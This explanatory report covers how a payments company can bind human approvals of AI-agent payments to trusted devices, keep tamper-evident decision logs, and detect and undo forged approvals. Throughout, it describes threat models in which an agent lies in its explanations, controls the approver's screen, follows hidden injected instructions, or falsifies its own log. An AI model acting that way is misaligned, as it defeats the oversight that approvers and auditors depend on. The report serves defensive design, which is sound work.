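Ledger devices are hardware wallets, which hold the keys to cryptocurrency accounts. Their rating describes what the hardware could do, since Ledger's existing apps don't provide this kind of approval.

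The result for security keys matters most to the payments company, which gave Ben one to protect his login. The key still protects against fake websites. But on a compromised laptop, touching the key shows only that Ben agreed to something, because the laptop chooses both what he sees and what the key signs. He needs a device with its own screen for item 417.

The paper doesn't rate synced passkeys, but they would probably not meet the strong level, because Ben could sync the key to a computer that the agent controls.

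Some of the ratings depend on how much the company trusts a supplier. For push approval, the researchers examined Duo Mobile, whose code isn't public, and gave it the benefit of the doubt on several points. If Duo checks attestation strictly, displays the exact request and reports the answer honestly, its Android app could reach the strong level for a company willing to rely on Duo. But the company would receive only an "allow" or "deny" from Duo, so it couldn't show an auditor a signed approval. It would also have to switch off fallback methods such as texted codes.

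### The Countersign prototype

Countersign is a working prototype for Android phones and iPhones. It follows the enrolment and approval steps in the example above and signs exactly the text shown on the screen. The core logic is about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each app, so a company with its own developers could build something similar.

An ordinary phone doesn't have a screen that only trusted hardware can control, so Countersign relies on the operating system to stop other apps from drawing over the approval page. Other software may still read the page, which is acceptable because the design doesn't depend on keeping the payment secret. The fingerprint or face check matters more, since accessibility software can imitate a tap but not a reading from the biometric sensor.

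The coordinator gets better evidence from Android than from an iPhone:

| | Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app genuine? | Google vouches for it | Apple vouches for it |
| Is the operating system intact? | Google checks at enrolment and again at each approval | Apple provides no evidence |
| Does each signature require a biometric check? | Hardware enforces this, and the attestation confirms it | The app sets this rule, and Apple's attestation doesn't confirm it |
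| When could an undetected compromise have begun? | Since the phone last started | Since enrolment |

The last row shows the main weakness. Attestation covers the phone's state at only one moment, and someone may break into it afterwards. Android's fresh checks reduce this risk but don't detect an attacker who takes over the core of the operating system while the phone is running.

Android used to offer a better screen for approvals, called Android Protected Confirmation. Secure hardware displayed the message and signed it, so an app didn't have to trust the operating system. The feature is now deprecated because of low adoption and high maintenance costs. Breckenridge and colleagues want phone makers to provide an equivalent.

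Countersign also has no procedure for a lost phone, so the company would have to protect the enrolment of a new phone as carefully as the recovery of Ben's login. The researchers show that the design can run on common phones but report no trial with real approvers.

### Does a second device make a difference?

Kodathala and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared Agent Step-Up, which asks for approval on a phone, with a version that showed the same trusted page on the agent's own computer and required no signature. The two versions gave identical results in 137 of 140 comparisons, and in all of the AgentDojo tests.

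The three differences came from standing approvals, which only the phone version offered, and not from the phone itself. For a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked a changed recipient, a standing approval reduced one attack's success rate from 20% to zero, because there were fewer requests to misread. For a careless approver, it increased the same attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless "yes" also covered later actions.

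The results conflict less than they appear to, because the tests never let the agent tamper with the computer's display. The agent could lie in its explanation and request harmful actions, but the approver always saw an accurate page. A page that the agent can't change works equally well on the computer and the phone. The same paper's threat model assumes a stronger attacker, who controls the agent's whole computer. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge this difference and base their case for the phone on the threat model and their proofs rather than on the tests.

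| | Experiments by Kodathala and colleagues | Theorems by Breckenridge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent controls | Its requests and explanations | The whole computer, including its screen |
| Confirmation on that computer | As effective as a phone in nearly every test | Can't be approval-binding without a trusted component |
| Kind of evidence | Tests with simulated approvers | Mathematical proof |
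| What it supports | A trusted page is enough against an agent that lies but can't alter the page | Approval must involve something outside the agent's control |

Theorem 7 allows the trusted component to be secure hardware inside the laptop instead of a second device, provided that it has suitable channels to Ben and to the coordinator. An ordinary confirmation window doesn't meet that condition, because whoever controls the operating system can imitate it.

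Ganesan's design addresses malicious code that runs with the user's own rights, but not an attacker with administrator control of the machine. It keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and can send high-risk actions to the person's phone for approval. This seems a reasonable compromise for everyday work.

Kodathala and colleagues think a second device is worthwhile if the agent's computer may be compromised or if someone else will later need proof of the approval. Both reasons apply to item 417, because the payment is large enough to attract an attacker who can infect Ben's laptop, and Chloe may want to check his signature when she audits the queue. Ana's smallest invoices probably don't justify the extra step, as long as the coordinator limits her daily total.

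The phone also has to stay out of the agent's reach. If Ben installs an assistant that can operate every app on his phone, moving the approval there adds little protection unless each signature also needs his fingerprint. Nobody has tested whether people check a payment's details more carefully on a separate device, and on a small screen they might check them less carefully.

### What the theorems leave out

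Approval-binding guarantees that Ben received the request and said yes, but not that he read or understood it. Breckenridge and colleagues exclude inattention from their model, so Ben could approve 50 payments without looking at any of them and every proof would be valid. However, he couldn't claim afterwards that the agent had approved them without him.

They don't discuss physical coercion, and the definition of approval doesn't account for it either, because Ben still sees the payment and touches the sensor when someone threatens him. A secret way to signal distress might help, but the company would have to design that separately.

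Strong protection also doesn't stop Ben from handing the device to another person. The Talisman requires a PIN, which he could tell Ana when he lends it to her. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, only a biometric check at every approval would prevent this. Countersign has such a check, but some phones let several people register their fingerprints, and any of them might then be able to approve. The company could give Ben a work phone and have the security officer watch him set it up. This would also establish that the enrolled phone is his, which is an assumption of the model.

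For the payments company, the theorems' largest omission is the possibility of a dishonest service, because they assume that the coordinator is honest. *counter-sign* (2026), a proposed internet standard unrelated to the Countersign app, warns that in many designs the service requesting an approval can also fabricate it. Its remedy is to separate proposing an action from authorising it.

Ben's signature makes fabrication harder if the payment system checks it too. The payment system needs an independent record of which public key belongs to Ben, kept where neither the coordinator nor Dev can change it. If it accepted whichever key the coordinator supplied, a dishonest coordinator could enrol a phone of its own under Ben's name.

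## How are forged decisions found, undone and attributed?

Some forged approvals will get past every check, and the company may not notice until a supplier complains or an auditor asks questions. An investigator then needs a decision record that shows much more than "Ben approved item 417".

### What a decision record must hold

The coordinator has to write the details down at the time, because limits change, sessions end and developers redesign screens. If Ben approves item 417 on his phone, the record might look like this (the values are invented).

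| Field | Entry for item 417 | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Payment agent, acting on a clerk's instruction | Whether someone approved their own request |
| Principal | User 0032 (Ben) | Whose authority the coordinator used |
| Role and limit at the time | Senior approver, €100,000 | Whether he had authority that day |
| Policy version | Payments policy, version 12 | Which rules applied |
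| Session | Session 7781 | Which other decisions came from the same session |
| Authentication | Hardware key, two minutes earlier | How strong and how recent the login was |
| Action digest | *h*, for €48,000 to SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT-1 | Whether the bank paid what he approved |
| Display | Page version 8 and a stored copy of its text | What he could have read |
| Outcome | Approved at 14:02 | What he decided, and when |
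| Signature | Valid under Ben's key 3 | Whether his device signed the approval |
| Execution | Paid at 14:03, with the bank's reference | Which payment to trace |

The session field should hold an identifier, never the token itself. The security context that Fatouros and colleagues define covers several of these fields. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds the action's inputs and outputs, the rule that matched and the approval status. Neither includes the page the approver saw. *Provable Authority* states that a person approves a digest, not a screen, which is the right test for releasing a payment. But nobody can work out from a digest what the approver read, so the record needs both the digest and the page.

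Ben's signature covers the payment but not his role, the policy version or the age of his login. The coordinator adds those fields, so they are only as reliable as the coordinator.

### Linking the entries

A hash chain makes it harder to change a record later. In the version described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), each entry contains its number and the hash of the entry before it, and the software calculates the entry's own hash from both of these and the content:

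*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *n* ‖ content of entry *n*)

Here are three entries, with short invented hashes. In the second, Ben refuses item 417.

| No. | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana approves item 416, €900 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Ben refuses item 417, €48,000 | 7c1e | b902 |
| 3 | Ana approves item 418, €2,300 | b902 | 4fa6 |

If Dev changes "refuses" to "approves", Chloe's checking program recalculates the second hash, gets e35d instead of b902, and reports the mismatch. If Dev also replaces b902 with e35d, the program finds a mismatch at entry 3 instead, because that entry still gives b902 as the previous hash.

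But Dev can also recalculate the third entry, and then the whole chain passes the check. Or he could delete the third entry, because the first two form a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log with this weakness, recommends keeping the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else. If Chloe has a note of "three entries, ending in 4fa6" that Dev can't alter, she will detect both changes. The software can also use a secret key in the calculation, which stops Dev from recalculating entries if he can edit the database but can't read the key.

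### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To check one entry in a hash chain, Chloe has to recalculate every entry from there to the latest hash she trusts. A Merkle tree makes this much faster by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, whose hashes are L₁ to L₄:

- *a* = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)
- *b* = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)
- root = H(*a* ‖ *b*)

If Chloe trusts the root and wants to check entry 2, she needs only L₁ and *b*. She calculates L₂ from the entry, then *a*, then the root. L₁ and *b* form an inclusion proof, which grows by one hash when the log doubles in length. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 KB of proof. A consistency proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Certificate Transparency, the public system that records the certificates websites use to identify themselves, works this way.

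The operator of such a log can still keep two versions, each of which passes its own checks, and show one to Chloe and the other to the bank. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the designers of Certificate Transparency recognised this danger but left the method of comparing versions to later work. A later design has a group of independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it.

A simpler measure is to anchor the log by regularly sending its latest hash to someone outside the company's control. For the payments company, this could be its external auditor. If the coordinator sends the hash every hour, Dev has up to an hour to rewrite a new entry unnoticed. The recipient also has to be independent in any dispute that might arise. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's integrity checks for its cloud logs rely on Amazon, so they don't help a customer in a dispute with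 Amazon. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same objection to any log that a company runs entirely by itself.

| What happens | Chain alone | Chain with its latest hash held outside | Merkle log with independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev edits one entry | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Dev edits an entry and recalculates the rest | Missed | Detected for entries the outside hash covers | Detected for entries under a signed root |
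| Dev deletes the latest entries | Missed | Detected for entries the outside hash covers | Detected for entries under a signed root |
| Chloe and the bank receive different logs | Missed | Detected if they compare hashes | Detected |
| The coordinator invents an approval by Ben | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The coordinator leaves out a decision | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### When the coordinator holds every key

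The last two rows are the same in every column because these methods protect entries only after the coordinator writes them. A compromised coordinator that holds all the signing keys can invent an approval, sign it, link it to the chain and send the new hash to the auditor.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites a preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small and can't show how often real software falsifies its log. But the hash chain's design predicts this failure, since a chain accepts whatever its writer puts in.

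Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue for a signed record of each experiment. The researcher must not hold the signing key, they argue, because he could then sign invented results. By the same reasoning, only Ben must hold the key that signs his approvals.

CHAP's optional signatures follow this rule. Each participant signs their own messages, and each message includes the hash of the previous log entry. According to Shahid and colleagues, a compromised Coordinator then can't forge new messages from Ben. If the Coordinator suppresses his refusal, he still has a record of sending it. Changing earlier log entries would leave hashes that no longer match.

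These protections have limits, some of which Shahid and colleagues state. If only the Coordinator signs the receipts for log entries, it can show different histories to different people, so Shahid and colleagues call for an outside log service whose witnesses answer to someone else. If a network failure separates two copies of the Coordinator, each can continue its own chain. Anyone can see afterwards that the chains differ, but the company has to decide which entries stand. A suppressed refusal is discovered only if Ben's software keeps his copy and someone compares it with the log. When Ben changes his key, the old key has to sign the change, which is impossible if he has lost the phone that holds it. The record then depends on how well the company protects the key recovery process.

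To find decisions that are missing from the log, Chloe needs a record from another source. The bank statement is ideal because the coordinator can't pay anyone without leaving an entry there. Suppose the company says that a person approved every payment above €10,000 in September. Zhao would have Chloe settle four things before she looks at any records: the exact policy, the period and payments, which records she needs and who writes them, and how she will reach a verdict. She can then reach one of three verdicts:

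- The records contradict the claim if the statement shows a payment and a complete, independent record of approvals has none for it.
- They support the claim if the statement covers every payment and each one has a valid approval.
- Otherwise the claim is undecidable, for example because the company lost a day of approvals when it moved its database.

Zhao proves, within a simple model, that a claim like this can never count as supported if all the records come from the party being audited. The method has not been tested, and Zhao's worked example uses invented records. It also can't catch every forgery, because if a thief approves item 417 with Ben's session, the statement and the approval still match.

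### What a signature proves about Ben

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes two kinds of non-repudiation. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that whoever held a private key made a signature, and ordinary cryptography can achieve it. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that the person understood and intended the result. How to achieve this is still an open problem, and the survey argues that more cryptography can't solve it. *Anumati* (2026) makes a similar distinction for consent to terms of service, where a record with a name and a time proves agreement but not understanding.

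Ben's signature still prevents him from claiming that the company made up the entry, but he can claim that someone else used his phone, that the page was false or that he misread it. The device's attestation, the stored page and the login details help to test the first two explanations, but nothing in the record can settle whether he misread the page.

The gap is fairly small for item 417 because Ben approves one exact payment. It is much wider if he tells an agent to "clear the overdue invoices" and the agent passes the work to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

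Human Delegation Provenance (HDP), which Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes, records that trail. A person's authorisation becomes a signed token with these parts:

- the person's identifier
- what they authorised, in plain language, with settings such as the permitted tools and the sensitivity of the data
- the session and an expiry time, by default after 24 hours
- a list of "hops", one for each agent that takes on the work, with the agent's name, the time and a summary of its action

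Each hop's signature covers the original authorisation and all earlier hops, so removing or changing a hop invalidates the signatures that follow. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the token without contacting a server. Two people can authorise something jointly if the second person's token refers to the first person's.

Dalugoda explicitly excludes attackers who have the issuer's private key. This matters because, in version 0.1, that one key signs the authorisation and every hop, so a hop proves that the issuer recorded it but not that the named agent did anything. If the coordinator issues the tokens, a compromised coordinator could invent Ben's instruction and the whole trail after it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version.

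HDP also doesn't enforce what the person authorised. If Ben authorises "this month's supplier invoices", the token doesn't stop an agent from paying last month's again. An agent tricked by a hidden instruction can record a false summary with a valid signature. Chloe could use HDP to trace a payment to Ben's instruction, but she would still need the decision record to see whether he approved €48,000.

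### Signs of a forged decision

A forged approval may have a perfect record but still differ from Ben's usual work. It might come at three in the morning or from a new device, take four seconds from opening to approval, or concern a kind of payment he never handles. These signs can also have innocent explanations, such as travel, a new phone or a rush at the end of the month.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends comparing an agent's behaviour with a learned baseline, as companies already do for people, but gives no false-alarm rates. Those rates matter because, when forgeries are rare, even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. In an example with invented figures, a company records 10,000 decisions a year, two of them forged, and its alarm detects 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of genuine decisions. The alarm would be correct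 an average of 1.8 times a year and false about 100 times, so only about one alarm in 57 would be real.

Two false alarms a week are tolerable if each one only holds a payment until Ben confirms it on his phone. If each one locked his account, two a week would be too many, and he would soon want the alarm switched off. Report URI's users had similar reason to complain when its stolen-cookie check logged them out by mistake.

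The closest measured evidence concerns agents' actions rather than approvers' sessions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied several rules to recordings of agents at work. A simple rule, based on whether an action only reads data or also changes something, would have prompted a person before the harmful action in 18 of 29 attacks. A rule that also considered whether the agent had already read data that it might leak would have done so in all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, the simple rule would have produced nine fewer prompts than the second rule's 1,904, but both averaged about 1.6 per run, which is a lot of interruptions. All 11 extra detections also depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and the recordings came from a single, older model.

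The company can also tell Ben about each large approval through a second channel, such as a message to his phone: "You approved €48,000 to a new account at 10:05." Ben knows better than any software whether he did. The message must go somewhere the thief can't delete it, so email is a poor choice if the thief may have access to his mailbox. It should let Ben stop the payment but never approve one, and it shouldn't contain a login link, because attackers would send fake copies with their own links. Ben will stop reading the messages if he gets 40 a day, so smaller approvals could go into a daily list.

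### Undoing the decisions in a stolen session

Suppose Ben logs in at 09:00, a thief copies his session token at 10:00, and the company finds out at 16:00. The company lacks the defences that could have shortened the thief's access.

The security officer first ends the session and cancels any delegation, standing approval or new passkey created in it. She then searches the log for every decision with that session's identifier. She starts at 09:00 instead of 10:00 because the time of the theft is only an estimate, so the list will include decisions that Ben really made.

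| Time | Decision | State at 16:00 | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:20 | Approve item 412, €15,000 | Paid | Asks Ben, and has another approver check the invoice |
| 10:05 | Approve item 417, €48,000 | Paid | Asks the bank to recall the money |
| 11:30 | Approve item 421, €22,000 | Due in the evening payment run | Holds it and has another approver decide it afresh |
| 13:10 | Refuse item 424, €12,000 | Closed | Reopens it for another approver |
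| 14:45 | Approve an email with a confidential price list | Sent | Warns the people affected |

The refusal belongs in the list because a thief can also do harm by blocking a genuine payment. The new approver should check the original invoices without seeing the earlier answers, and the coordinator must not reuse any approval from the session. Ben can help identify his own decisions, but his memory isn't proof, and he may want to disown a mistake.

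Nobody should delete the forged records, since the police, the bank and Chloe may need them. In CHAP, a rollback adds corrective entries and leaves the earlier ones in place. The entry for item 417 would stay in the log, and a later entry would mark it as forged and name the person who concluded that it was.

Some actions are easier for the company to reverse than others. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. The company must have a full record of the earlier state, it must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Item 417 doesn't meet the last two. If the bank recovers the money, that compensates for the payment but doesn't erase it. The email can't be undone at all, because deleting it wouldn't make the recipient forget the prices.

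Restoring an old copy can also cause new damage. If the thief changed the supplier file at 11:00, restoring yesterday's backup would remove the false account number, but also every genuine change made since the backup. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the old copy erased the later edits. Merging the versions kept them when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and the software left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

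Some recovery software automates these steps. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that builds its recovery plan from the log of completed actions and marks those it can't undo. The system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also looks for an action to compensate for each logged one, but if it finds none, it treats the original as having no side effects. After this theft, that could leave the email off the list of damage. Recovery software should refer any action without a known remedy to a person.

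The company must also avoid paying twice. If the bank never confirmed a payment, the company doesn't know whether the money left, so it should check with the bank before trying again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that blindly repeating an unconfirmed request creates a duplicate.

### Holding back an action that can't be undone

A payment is much easier to cancel before it leaves. One of the recovery systems compared in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* keeps an agent's outgoing effects in a staged outbox until they pass validation. The company could do the same with approved payments. With a 24-hour hold, item 417 and the email would still have been in the outbox at 16:00. With a four-hour hold, the payment would have left at 14:05, but the company could still have stopped the email.

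Such holds could be useful for many kinds of action. Waghmare and Sufi's register covers 536 tools that agents can call, of which 203 do more than read data. They put 115 of those 203 (57%) in the most severe of their five classes. These ratings are drafts, and when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, he agreed with only half. Most of his changes were to a more severe class, so the register may understate the problem.

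A hold helps only if somebody notices the forgery before the hold ends. CircleCI first heard of its intruder 13 days after the infection, and few companies could delay every payment that long. A short hold therefore depends on the message to Ben's phone to alert him in time.

A hold delays every genuine payment. If it costs *c* per payment in missed discounts, annoyed suppliers and staff time, and the forged payments it stops have an average value of *L*, it pays for itself when these forgeries make up more than *c*/*L* of all held payments. With an invented cost of €5 and a loss of €48,000, that is one payment in 9,600. The company could reduce the cost by holding only large payments and payments to new or recently changed accounts, and exempting routine ones such as the same rent to the same landlord.

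Circumstances can also change during a hold, so the coordinator has to run its last checks before payment at the end of the hold, not the start. Many people should be allowed to cancel the payment during the hold, but nobody should be able to shorten the hold alone.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Logs from remote biometric systems that need two people to confirm a match must also identify those people.

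The Act sets outcomes and leaves the technical design open, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes. It doesn't require hash chains, signatures or outside witnesses. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could therefore meet the logging duty and still be unable to show whether Ben approved item 417.

The logging duties start on the same postponed dates as the oversight duties, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and all three articles are in those sections. The payments company should keep its own records for longer than six months in any case, because it may not discover a false invoice until the annual audit.

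Keeping records for longer can conflict with privacy law. Shahid and colleagues say that CHAP hasn't yet reconciled a log that nobody may alter with the right to erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *aiAuthZ* offers a partial answer. It stores personal details encrypted, and the chain covers only a digest of them. After the retention period, the software erases the encrypted details and records the erasure, and the chain still passes its checks. Chloe could still verify that someone approved item 417, and when, but she couldn't read the invoice. The digest should include a random value that the software also erases. Otherwise, someone could guess a short detail, such as an account number, and test the guess against the digest.
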